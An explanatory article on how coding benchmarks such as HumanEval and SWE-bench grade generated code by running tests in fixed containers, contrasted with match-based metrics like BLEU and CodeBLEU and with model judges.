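# Benchmarks that grade generated code by running it in a fixed environment

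## How does a benchmark grade code by running it?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare how well they write software. In an execution-based benchmark, a program runs the model's code and records whether it did what the task required. The benchmark's builders fix the versions of the programming language, libraries and operating system files in the environment where the code runs, so that different models, or the same model tested in different months, face the same conditions.

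AI companies rely on these scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that scores on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models after its release in August 2024. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, so grading errors can affect judgements about safety.

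### The parts of an execution-based benchmark

Each task begins with a description, usually in English, of what the code should do. It normally also includes a reference solution, written by a person and not shown to the model. The benchmark grades the model's code with unit tests, short pieces of code that each call one part of a program with a chosen input and compare the result with the correct one. For a function that adds one to every number in a list, a test might pass in [1, 2, 3] and check that the function returns [2, 3, 4].

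Most modern code needs other software to run. A program that draws charts may need a library for handling tables of numbers, which in turn needs a particular version of Python. Each of these is a dependency, and if one is missing or has the wrong version, a correct program can fail its tests. Benchmark builders therefore store the operating system files, the dependencies and the code for a task together in a fixed snapshot called an image. A computer can use the image to start a container, a running copy isolated from the rest of the machine. After the test, the operator deletes the container, and the next run starts from the same image. Docker is the usual software for this.

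The harness is the program that prepares the environment, inserts the model's code, runs the tests and records the result.

The code may come from a model that answers once or from a coding agent. An agent is a language model coupled to software, called a scaffold, that lets it open and edit files, run commands and read the output before it decides on the next step. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) conclude that the scaffold affects scores as much as the model does. They report that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o's from 23% to 33.2% when one public scaffold replaced another.

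### A function-level task: HumanEval

Grading by tests is older than today's models. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) gathered 18,356 short C++ programs from a programming-contest website, and tests for each problem. Their system had to turn a line-by-line description into a working program. They accepted the program only if it compiled and printed the right output on every test, including hidden tests that the system could not use during its search. They name NAPS, an earlier dataset with tests, as their inspiration.

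Two years later, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the same standard to Python functions described in ordinary English. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, each about as hard as an easy job-interview question, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their model, Codex, on a large share of the public code on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share their work. GitHub already had solutions to existing exercises, and they counted more than ten public collections of answers to problems from one contest site alone.

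The first HumanEval problem is to write a function named `has_close_elements`, which takes a list of numbers and a threshold and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, reprints the problem on the *HumanEval* page of its documentation. The model receives the function's name, its input types, a one-sentence description and two worked examples, and has to write the body. The reference solution uses two nested loops to compare every pair of numbers.

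A model might instead sort the list and compare only neighbours, which is also correct and passes. Now suppose the program skips the sorting step. It then compares each number only with the next one in the original order, and it still gives the right answer on both worked examples in the prompt. But one of the tests calls the function with the list `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0]` and a threshold of 0.1, where the correct answer is True because 2.0 occurs twice. The two 2.0s are not neighbours, so the unsorted program returns False, and that one wrong answer makes the whole attempt fail.

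The harness that accompanies the benchmark, OpenAI's *human-eval*, records each attempt as "passed", "failed" or "timed out". It needs a time limit because a faulty program may loop forever. The harness runs quickly. In a sample log, it tests 32,800 programs, 200 for each problem, in about sixteen minutes.

Anyone who runs such a harness is executing code that nobody has read. Chen and colleagues considered this dangerous because generated programs are often wrong and the model learned from public code that includes malicious programs. They wanted to stop a generated program from altering the host computer, persisting on it, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. Container software such as Docker can share some of the host's resources with its containers, which a hostile program might exploit, so they chose gVisor, a container system that imitates those resources instead of exposing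 the real ones. They also added firewall rules that blocked all network traffic except what they needed to control the experiment. In the public version of the harness, OpenAI disabled the line that executes the model's code, so users have to read the warning and enable that line themselves.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

The software that runs a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a working function on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Benchmarks therefore commonly report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all its tests.

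Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, whose version was called "success rate at B" and had a stricter rule. The system could try up to B candidate programs on the public tests, but it then had to submit one, which also had to pass the hidden tests. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of the k attempts passes. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants one working function and has no tests to identify a correct attempt.

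The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k attempts per problem and see whether any succeeds. That is right on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew n attempts, more than they needed (200, for values of k up to 100), counted the number c that passed, and computed:

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so the bottom of the fraction is the number of possible groups of k attempts. The top is the number of those groups with only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen group contains no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the group contains at least one.

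If a model makes n = 5 attempts at a problem and c = 2 pass, there are ten possible pairs of attempts (k = 2). Three of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimated chance that at least one of two attempts passes is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.

Calculating pass@2 directly from the observed success rate gives an estimate that is too low on average. With two passes out of five, this shortcut uses a success rate of 0.4, so the chance that two attempts both fail is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and pass@2 is 0.64. But 0.4 is only an estimate from five attempts, and the shortcut treats it as the model's true rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.4, so the true pass@2 is 0.64. Someone who repeats the five-attempt experiment many times will get different numbers of successes. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the formula gives exactly 0.64, while the shortcut gives 0.592, even though the shortcut is correct in runs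 with exactly two successes.

Chen and colleagues prove the general case and show that the shortfall persists even when n is more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that used the shortcut could appear to have a better model just by drawing more attempts. With fewer than k attempts, no unbiased estimate exists, and OpenAI's harness reports no figure.

### A repository-level task: SWE-bench

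Writing one short function is a small part of a programmer's work. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied execution-based grading to whole software projects, with 2,294 tasks from 12 widely used Python projects on GitHub. Users on GitHub open issues to report faults or request features. A programmer can respond with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code.

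A merged pull request that resolves an issue and also changes the project's tests contains nearly everything a benchmark task needs. The text of the issue becomes the task description, and a snapshot of the project from just before the change becomes the starting point. Jimenez and colleagues split the pull request in two. The changes to test files become the task's tests, and the remaining changes become the reference solution, also called the gold patch. (A patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove.) The projects average 438,000 lines of code, while the gold patches change an average of about 33 lines in one or two files.

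The task django\_\_django-11099 is short enough to follow from end to end. Django is a framework for building websites, with two checks on usernames, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that both checks accept a name that ends in a line break. Both use the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few other characters, but in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final line break. The gold patch changes one line in each check, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

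The model receives the issue and the snapshot of Django. It does not receive the tests or the gold patch. It has to find the right file among thousands and hand back a patch, which the harness of Jimenez and colleagues then grades as follows:

1. It resets the project to the snapshot and installs it in an environment with suitable dependencies.
2. It applies the test changes from the original pull request.
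3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the harness tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails too, the task scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the pull request had changed and turns the log into a list of tests, each with a pass or a fail.
5. It compares this list with two lists stored with the task.

The current version, which SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* documents, does all this in Docker containers, with an image for each task.

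Each task has two stored lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution is in place, so they show whether the fault is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and they catch repairs that break something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

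Django 4.2's *test_validators.py* illustrates this for the username task. One test gives the all-alphabets check a list of valid names, including "joe" and "René", and a list of invalid ones, including a name that ends with a line break. A second test does much the same for the English-letters check. Both tests would fail on the old code because it accepts the name with the line break. The file also tests that Django refuses a seven-character password when the minimum is eight. The username repair does not change the password code, so this test passes before and after.

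There is no partial credit, so a model that repairs only the English-letters check leaves the other test failing and the task unresolved. A patch that rejects all usernames would deal with the line break but fail on "joe". An equivalent repair passes even if it differs from the gold patch. Grosse had proposed also changing the start of the pattern from `^` to `\A`. The programmer who made the repair tried this, confirmed that the two behave identically here, and went back to `^`. A model that follows the suggestion in the issue exactly will therefore pass, whereas a grader that measured resemblance to the gold patch could mark it down. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resemble the reference solution more closely than right ones do.

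When the benchmark appeared in 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had reviewed, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the early models had to write a patch from a few retrieved files, without the tools that modern agents have.

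A harness can also grade work other than patches. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, and the tasks use a format from a framework called Harbor. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script. The script runs inside the environment and, in the simplest case, writes a 1 for success or a 0 for failure to a file. The agent's result can therefore be anything a script can inspect, such as a program that now starts or a file with the right contents.

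### Checking a task before use

A broken task still produces verdicts, so benchmark builders test the grading on two submissions whose correct verdicts they already know. The reference solution must pass, and an empty change, which leaves the code as it was, must fail.

Jimenez and colleagues ran this check on each candidate task when they built SWE-bench. They installed the project, added the new tests, ran them once without the gold patch and once with it, and kept the task only if at least one test went from fail to pass. They also used these two runs to list the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Of 93,139 pull requests, 11,407 had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests, and 2,294 of those remained after the runs and the inspection of their logs. Many of those dropped at this stage would not install or run.

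Users can repeat the check on the reference solution themselves. SWE-bench's harness accepts the word "gold" in place of a file of model answers and then grades the gold patches. Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* describes the equivalent for Harbor, a script containing the reference solution, which should make all the tests pass. It notes that public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench require such a script. Repeating the check is useful on a new machine because if the reference solution fails there, the fault lies in the environment or the tests, and a model's failure on the same task doesn't show that its code is wrong.

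The check shows that the environment works and that the tests accept one right answer and reject an empty one. It covers only those two submissions, though, so it is weak evidence of how the tests would grade the many others a model might produce. Suppose the only tests for `has_close_elements` were the two worked examples from its prompt. The reference solution would pass and an empty function would fail, so the task would look sound, but the program that omits the sort would also pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) note in discussing SWE-bench that tests are rarely exhaustive, so a patch can pass them and still not do what the developers expected.

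Tests can also be too strict, and the check doesn't detect this because the reference solution and the tests usually come from the same pull request. A programmer who invents a name for a new function will use it in both. Jimenez and colleagues discarded tasks whose logs showed missing-name errors in the tests. Even so, OpenAI found a case in SWE-bench Verified, where three engineers had reviewed every task. The issue asks for pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. The gold patch passes because its author chose that name, and the empty change fails, as the check requires. But a model that solves the problem correctly under any other name also fails, before any of its solution runs. Newer benchmarks have faulty tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in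 coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement, are broken.

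## Why run the code instead of comparing it with a reference solution?

Running generated code takes preparation and carries some risk, and for years most researchers avoided it. Instead, they measured how closely the model's code resembled each task's reference solution. This kind of score, called a match-based metric, needs no container, dependencies or tests. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists thirteen code-generation papers and systems from 2016 to 2022, ten of which reported BLEU, a match-based metric that came from machine translation.

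### How BLEU and CodeBLEU work

To compute BLEU, a program splits both pieces of code into tokens, the smallest meaningful units, such as a name, a number or a bracket. It then takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive tokens in the model's code and works out what share of the runs of each length also occur in the reference solution. A repeated run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing one matching word over and over does not raise the score. If p1 to p4 are the four shares, then:

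BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short answers. It is 1 if the model's code is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of tokens in the reference and c is the number in the model's code. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, objected that BLEU treats code like prose. A programming language has a few reserved words that matter more than the rest, its statements nest inside one another like the branches of a tree, and each instruction has one exact meaning. They proposed a weighted sum of four scores:

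CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

BLEU_weight compares only single tokens and counts reserved words such as `return` five times as much as other tokens. For Match_ast, a parser turns each program into a syntax tree, in which a loop, for example, is a branch containing the statements it repeats. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves, which hold variable names, because a different name does not make a program wrong. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the model's tree.

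Match_df compares data flow, that is, where each variable gets its value. Ren and colleagues show why this matters with a function that should return the mean of a list. A faulty copy ends in `return x` where the reference has `return y`. BLEU is 95.47 and the tree match is a perfect 100, since the trees differ only in a leaf, but the data flow differs because the returned value comes from another variable. Ren and colleagues first gave each part a weight of 0.25. After trying seven combinations, they recommended 0.4 each for the tree and data flow matches and 0.1 each for the other two parts.

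### A right answer that scores 20 and a wrong one that scores 87

Suppose the task is to add up a list of prices, and the reference solution does it with a loop:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result = result + p
    return result
```

One model uses Python's built-in function for sums, which is also correct:

```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
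```

Another model reproduces the loop but writes `result = result - p`, with a minus sign instead of the plus. Not counting line breaks and indentation, the reference and the faulty copy each have 21 tokens, and the rewrite has 11.

| | Correct rewrite | Copy with the wrong operator |
|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of 1 token | 8 of 11 | 20 of 21 |
| Matching runs of 2 tokens | 5 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
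| Matching runs of 3 tokens | 4 of 9 | 16 of 19 |
| Matching runs of 4 tokens | 3 of 8 | 14 of 18 |
| Penalty for short answers | 0.40 | 1 |
| BLEU | 20 | 87 |

When solutions are scored by how closely their text matches the reference, a copy of the reference with a mistaken minus sign loses points only for the stretches of text that include that sign. A correct rewrite loses points for its different wording and again for being short, although many programmers would prefer it. Running both on the list [2, 3] reveals the error, because the rewrite correctly returns 5 and the copy returns −5.

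CodeBLEU does not solve this problem. Its syntax-tree match ignores the leaves of the tree, and the operator is a leaf, so the faulty copy scores 100. The data-flow match is also 100 because the result depends on the same variables. The keyword-weighted score is 97. The faulty copy's overall CodeBLEU is 96 with equal weights and 98 with the weights that Ren and colleagues recommend.

### What happens with real answers

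Chen and colleagues tested on HumanEval whether BLEU scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They scored every answer from their largest Codex model and, for four randomly chosen problems, plotted the scores of right and wrong answers separately. The two distributions overlapped so much that no cut-off would have separated them. The high-scoring failures were real errors, because a program that fails a test the reference solution passes cannot be equivalent to it. The researchers concluded that a rise in BLEU may not mean that a model writes more working programs.

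Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, using a broader dataset called ODEX. It has 945 short Python problems from Stack Overflow, with requests in English, Spanish, Japanese or Russian. The problems involve 79 libraries, whereas most HumanEval problems need none. Wang and colleagues compared test results with BLEU, CodeBLEU and three other metrics from language research, ROUGE, METEOR and ChrF. When they plotted the scores of answers from the strongest Codex model, BLEU scores hardly differed between passing and failing answers, and the other four metrics showed a similar pattern.

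BLEU scores were misleading for some answers in ODEX, as in the invented example above. One task was to double every value in a dictionary, Python's table of names and values. The reference solution uses a single call to `update`, while the model wrote a correct two-line loop that scored 4.8 out of 100. Another task was to find every place where a pattern occurs in a text. The model's answer matched the reference except that it used `match`, which looks only at the start of the text, instead of `findall`. It failed its test but scored 92.5. A third answer left out one space inside a secret key and still scored 100, because BLEU discards spaces when it splits the text into tokens.

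Wang and colleagues also list a more debatable advantage. Asked for code to decode the string "4a4b4c", the model wrote the decoded text, "JKL", and the test accepted it because the result was correct. That answer is fine for someone who wanted only that string decoded but useless to someone who wanted a method for decoding strings, and checking one fixed result does not show whether the code provides such a method.

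### Why a metric can rank models and still misjudge answers

Match-based metrics are better at comparing whole models than at judging individual answers. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) introduced RepoExec, a benchmark built from 355 functions in Python projects. Models' average CodeBLEU scores had a correlation of 0.92 with their pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But the CodeBLEU scores of individual right and wrong answers overlapped considerably.

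Both findings can hold because averaging removes most of the noise in individual scores. If right answers score 45 on average and wrong ones 35, with a typical spread of 20 points in each group, a randomly chosen right answer will outscore a randomly chosen wrong one only about 64% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. But if two models each answer 1,000 problems, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 30%, their scores will average about 41 and 38. Chance typically shifts an average over 1,000 answers by less than a point, so the better model will nearly always have the higher average. The score of any one of the 2,000 answers is still not a reliable sign of whether that answer is right.

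Ren and colleagues asked ten programmers to rate generated code from 1 to 5. They found correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between CodeBLEU and the ratings, slightly higher than for BLEU on all three tasks, but they calculated each correlation from the averages of only three or four systems. Poor code can also score highly. In their bug-repair task, the weakest system scored 90.35 on BLEU and 80.81 on CodeBLEU, but the programmers rated its output 1.4 out of 5 on average. A repaired function is nearly identical to the broken one, so a system can score well by changing almost nothing.

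Ranking models by average similarity score also assumes that their correct answers resemble the reference solutions about equally. If one model has learned the dataset's style and another writes equally good code in its own style, the first will score higher. On ODEX's Spanish problems, the newer of two large Codex models solved 47.4% in one attempt and the older one 36.9%, but the older one had the higher BLEU score, 20.4 against 18.5.

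Evtikhiev and Sokolov tested the assumption by having programmers rate answers to 472 short Python tasks from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), without telling them which model had written each answer. Codex and an older system called TranX scored almost the same on BLEU, at 33.04 and 33.14, but on the programmers' ratings, converted to a 100-point scale, Codex scored 59.85 and TranX 40.10. Part of the reason may be that TranX had learned the dataset's style from thousands of training examples, whereas Codex saw only three in its prompt.

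Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and Sokolov made dozens of artificial models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. They then checked how often each metric agreed with human ratings about which of two models was better. When two models differed by five to ten BLEU points, BLEU still disagreed with the ratings in 12% of pairs. With gaps below five points, no metric agreed with people reliably enough to meet their 95% standard. Across all pairs, CodeBLEU disagreed with people in 16.5%, only slightly less than BLEU at 18.0%. ChrF, which compares runs of characters and has no part designed for code, disagreed least, at 8.5%. Most answers in this dataset are a single line, which leaves CodeBLEU little structure to compare.

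These ratings measure helpfulness rather than correctness, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov had too few of them, about 4.5 per answer, to assess the metrics on single answers. Their result therefore applies to scores over many answers, where match-based metrics are strongest. A benchmark that reports the percentage of tasks solved needs a verdict on every task, which these metrics can't provide because the scores of right and wrong answers overlap.

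### The case for not running the code

Ren and colleagues rejected test-based evaluation as impractical because it needs a separate design for each programming language, the right compiler and enough computing power. Evtikhiev and Sokolov add that people have to write new tasks and tests for each kind of programming. Running generated programs also carries a security risk that comparing text avoids.

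Tests also give no credit for an answer that is almost right. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of a request to remove the empty values from a dictionary. One answer does roughly that but fails to run because of a stray bracket at the end. Another just lists all the values. Both fail, though a programmer could fix the first in seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest that a high BLEU score on a failed answer can indicate an error that is easy to fix, as with `match` and `findall`. Evtikhiev and Sokolov thought this limitation was especially important for small models, which might pass too few tests for a fair comparison. That concern was reasonable in 2022 but matters little for current models, which solve most of the tasks in several well-known benchmarks.

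Comparing code with the reference solution can also reveal duplication that tests miss. A model may write working code that duplicates functions the project already has, which leaves the maintainers with two versions to look after. Hai and colleagues measure this with the Dependency Invocation Rate. They list the project's functions, classes and variables that the reference solution uses and calculate what share of them the model's code also uses. GPT-4o solved 37.1% of their problems and used 81% of the listed items. A smaller model, CodeLlama-13b-Python, solved slightly more, 38.7%, but used only 62%. A low rate doesn't prove that the code is bad, since a good solution may need different functions, but the rate is a useful supplement to the tests.

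The most durable argument for comparing text is that it can score code that nobody can readily run or test. Many projects lack clear installation instructions, and Hai and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks built from whole projects often fell back on match-based metrics for this reason. Other projects have no suitable tests. More than 99% of the functions found for DevEval, a benchmark built from whole projects, had to be discarded because no test covered them.

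### Can a model judge the code instead?

A language model can grade code without running it, and unlike BLEU it can recognise that a loop and a call to `sum` do the same thing. If its grades were accurate, a benchmark would not need environments or tests.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 programming requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent works through a chain one request at a time, building on the code it has already written. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent does not see the results. In a separate experiment, models had to accept or reject finished code without knowing who had written it. They were right 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The models used in the paper's separate experiments included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so outdated models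 do not explain the result.

The agents did not make up for this by testing their own work. They typically declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but Cuadron and Gupta found that this barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake. On average, the ten agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when, after each failed request, they were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair their work. The hidden tests therefore provided information that the agents could not produce themselves.

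The 53% depends on the hidden tests being right, since a reviewer who correctly accepts good code will seem mistaken if a test wrongly rejects it. To guard against this, Cuadron and Gupta required models from three different families to agree that each request's description matched its tests, and required the original developers' code to pass every test. Some faulty tests may remain, but they would have to be very common to make a good reviewer score near chance.

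Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, report a much better judge. It receives the issue, the reference patch and the patch to be judged, and works as follows:

1. It writes two to four questions, such as where in the project the repair should take effect and what else it might break.
2. For each question, a separate agent searches the project's files with tools that can read but not change or run them, and returns a short answer with evidence.
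3. The judge reads the answers together with both patches and gives a score between 0 and 1 for the chance that the patch is correct.

One of their cases shows the advantage over text comparison. A patch for matplotlib, a charting library, passed its tests but was written differently from the reference patch. It scored 0.468 out of 1 on text similarity, and an earlier model trained as a judge gave it 0.035. The agents confirmed that the fix covered both the horizontal and vertical axes, and the new judge gave it 0.996.

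Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50, and the imaginary BLEU scores above would give 64. On attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, their judge reached 81.0, compared with 75.9 for GPT-5.4 without special training. On a benchmark with several programming languages, it reached 72.1 and GPT-5.4 reached 59.5. The same judge still reached 78.3 on SWE-bench Verified without asking any questions, so most of its accuracy does not come from searching the project.

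These figures do not contradict the 53%, because AUC measures how well a judge ranks patches, while Cuadron and Gupta counted correct decisions to accept or reject. Zeng and colleagues also gave their judge the reference patch. Cuadron and Gupta wanted to know whether an agent could check work in ordinary use, where no reference solution exists yet. A benchmark has one, so the higher figures are more relevant to grading. Still, an AUC of 81 means that the wrong patch gets the higher score in about one pair in five.

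Zeng and colleagues built the judge mainly for training other models, where such errors matter less. They collected 16,000 attempts at programming tasks, kept the highest-scoring quarter and trained a small model on those. They then used the judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns to favour the attempts that get higher rewards. The resulting model solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for a version trained with real test results as the reward. Each wrong verdict in a benchmark becomes part of the published result, but training draws on thousands of scores and can succeed if they are right on average, just as BLEU can sometimes rank models.

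Zeng and colleagues' method also depends on running code. They trained the judge on patches for 3,700 issues that tests had already labelled right or wrong, and kept only the examples in which the teacher model's verdict agreed with the tests. They measured the judge's accuracy against test results, and the 62.0% figure comes from tests in the usual containers. The judge saves the work of building an environment for every project, but it doesn't save time once an environment exists. It took about 180 seconds per attempt, the longest of the three reward methods they timed, one of which ran the tests.

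### What execution demands in return

Whoever writes a test has to specify in advance what counts as a correct result, which can be difficult for anything beyond simple functions. When Wang and colleagues wrote the tests for ODEX, they encountered three kinds of problem that never arise when code is compared as text.

One ODEX task is to write code that sends a request to a website. A test that actually sent the request could fail because the site was down or had changed, so Wang and colleagues used a mock, a stand-in for the real function that immediately returns the web's standard code for success. The test then gives the same result every time, but it relies on a guess about how the generated code will send the request. A correct program that uses a different library would bypass the mock and try to reach the real site.

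Some code is random by design. If the task is to produce random whole numbers from 3 to 5, there is no single correct output to compare with. Wang and colleagues instead check that every number is whole and within the bounds. All correct programs pass this test, but a program that always returns 4 also passes.

Even checking whether two results are equal can require special code. In Python, `a == b` normally does this. But if `a` and `b` are arrays from NumPy, a widely used numerical library, it compares each pair of elements and returns a separate answer for each, so a test that expects a single yes or no stops with an error. The test has to call NumPy's `array_equal` instead, and other libraries need their own checks for their objects.

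Preparing problems for execution takes skilled labour. Wang and colleagues screened twenty applicants, gave candidates a trial with five tasks and hired four computer science students, who had to run every test against the reference solution before submitting it. They produced 1,707 tests, fewer than two per problem. More than half of the problems use at least one library, so the students also had to list the libraries each solution required.

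## How is each task given its own fixed environment?

HumanEval needs only one environment because its problems use little beyond Python. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, use one small Python 3.12 image for every HumanEval problem. For SWE-bench, the software loads a different image for each task.

### Why one environment cannot serve every task

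SWE-bench tasks come from many years of each project's history, during which the software the projects depend on kept changing. Epoch AI, which built images for almost the whole benchmark, describes a Django task from 2015 that runs on Python 3.5 and a later one that runs on Python 3.6. Matplotlib tasks use Python 3.5 for versions 1.0 to 2.2 of the library and Python 3.8 for versions 3.1 to 3.4.

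A Python environment has one version of Python and normally one version of each library, so installing what one task needs can break another. If a harness ran every task with the newest versions, some older projects would not start, and their reference solutions would fail along with the models' patches.

Even the tools that install the software differ between tasks. Epoch AI's engineer wanted to shrink the images by telling pip, Python's package installer, not to keep copies of the files it downloads. Setting the option `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR` to 1, as current instructions recommend, worked on the first few images. But builds for some of the oldest tasks crashed because they used pip 10, and pip mishandled the value 1 until version 19. It took the engineer a day to find that the value 0 turns off the copies in both old and new versions, because pip's developers had preserved an old quirk.

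### From conda to containers

The first SWE-bench harness used conda, a program that keeps several Python environments on one computer, each with its own Python version and libraries, so a 2015 task and a 2020 task can run on the same machine. But conda manages only the packages that someone installs through it. Compilers, system libraries and personal settings still come from the user's computer, and if the builder lists a library without a version, the installer selects the version. A user who posted in SWE-bench's *Issues* in May 2024 was "really struggling" to run tasks that needed early Python versions.

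The SWE-bench team tightened the setup in April 2024. It published a bug report on 5 April and ten days later released version 1.1.0 of the harness, which specifies versions for the packages that tasks install. The release also corrected the version of astroid in pylint's installation script, according to release notes reproduced by the security company Safety CLI. Pylint uses astroid to read Python code, so the wrong version can make pylint's tests fail regardless of what the model wrote. In SWE-bench's change log, the team tells users to avoid certain earlier releases because it had to re-validate some of their evaluation settings.

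Results still varied between platforms and between users' configurations. The SWE-bench team had expected conda environments to be enough, but in *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) it called this approach "underspecified" in hindsight. Version 2.0.0, released on 27 June 2024, runs each task in a Docker container started from that task's own image. With the new harness, the reference solutions passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks, and on all 300 tasks in the smaller SWE-bench Lite. The team gave no comparable figure for the conda setup, so it is unclear how many tasks the change fixed.

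Conda is still used, but it now runs inside the image, where the surrounding operating system files are the same for every user.

### Building the environment for one Django task

Docker builds an image from a Dockerfile, a text file of instructions such as "copy this file" or "run this command". Each instruction that changes the file system adds a layer, which records what changed. Docker keeps finished layers, so if someone edits an instruction, it rebuilds only that layer and the ones after it. Putting software that many tasks share at the start of the build, and anything specific to one task at the end, therefore lets Docker reuse more layers.

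SWE-bench builds each task's environment through a series of three images, each based on the one before. Epoch AI describes all three for the task django\_\_django-13371, which it picked at random from around the middle of the Django tasks.

The base image starts from Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux. The build adds general tools with apt, Ubuntu's package installer, and then downloads a specific release of Miniconda, a small version of conda.

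For the environment image, a script uses conda to create an environment named "testbed" with Python 3.6. The script then writes a list of the libraries that Django and its tests need and passes it to pip. One line of the list, `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, allows any version of asgiref from 3.3.2 upwards. Another line includes colorama only on Windows, so the same list can produce different environments on different systems.

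The task image adds Django itself, in four steps:

1. The script copies the Django project from GitHub, including its recorded history.
2. It resets the files to one commit, a saved state of the project. A 40-character code beginning `3a9f192b` identifies the commit.
3. It removes the link to the copy on GitHub, so that an ordinary update command can't fetch later changes, including the solution.
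4. It installs Django in "editable" mode. Python then reads Django's code directly from the project folder, and a model's patch takes effect without a new installation.

Most of this work serves many tasks at once:

| Image | What it adds | Images for Django | Images for all of SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ubuntu 22.04, system tools, Miniconda | 1 | 1 |
| Environment | One version of Python and a list of libraries | 12 | About 60 |
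| Task | The project's code at one commit | 850 | 2,294 |

The 850 Django tasks share 12 environment images, about 71 per image, so the build installs Python and the main libraries 12 times instead of 850. Sharing is reasonable because two Django tasks a week apart need nearly the same libraries. The last installation step adds anything that a particular commit needs and the shared image lacks, which was almost nothing for django\_\_django-13371.

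Builders can choose which image a step belongs in. The original scripts for some Matplotlib tasks installed many system packages, including the typesetting program TeX, separately in every task image. The packages depend only on the version of Matplotlib, so Epoch AI moved them to the shared environment image. For Django, it moved the step that copies the project's history to the environment image too, so only the reset to its own commit is left in each task image. These changes save storage, and Epoch AI kept them simple to be confident that the finished environments were still the same as the originals.

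A task image may also need to leave out files that would reveal the answer. *ICAE-Bench* is a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from vague requests, based on existing open-source projects. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first check that a project's own tests all pass in Docker. They then package an image that keeps the installed software, so the agent can run programs, but omits the original code, the tests and any files left over from construction.

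### What happens when the harness runs a task

The June 2024 version of the harness built the images on each user's computer. The current version uses images that are already built. SWE-bench's *swebench 5.0.2* includes one command to build or download them and another to check whether they exist in the registry, an online store of images.

SWE-bench's *Harness API* contains the code for each run. The harness looks for the task's image on the computer, downloads it if it isn't there, starts a container and applies the model's patch. If the first command for applying the patch fails, the harness restores the original files and tries another that tolerates more mismatch between the patch and the files. It tries up to four commands in all.

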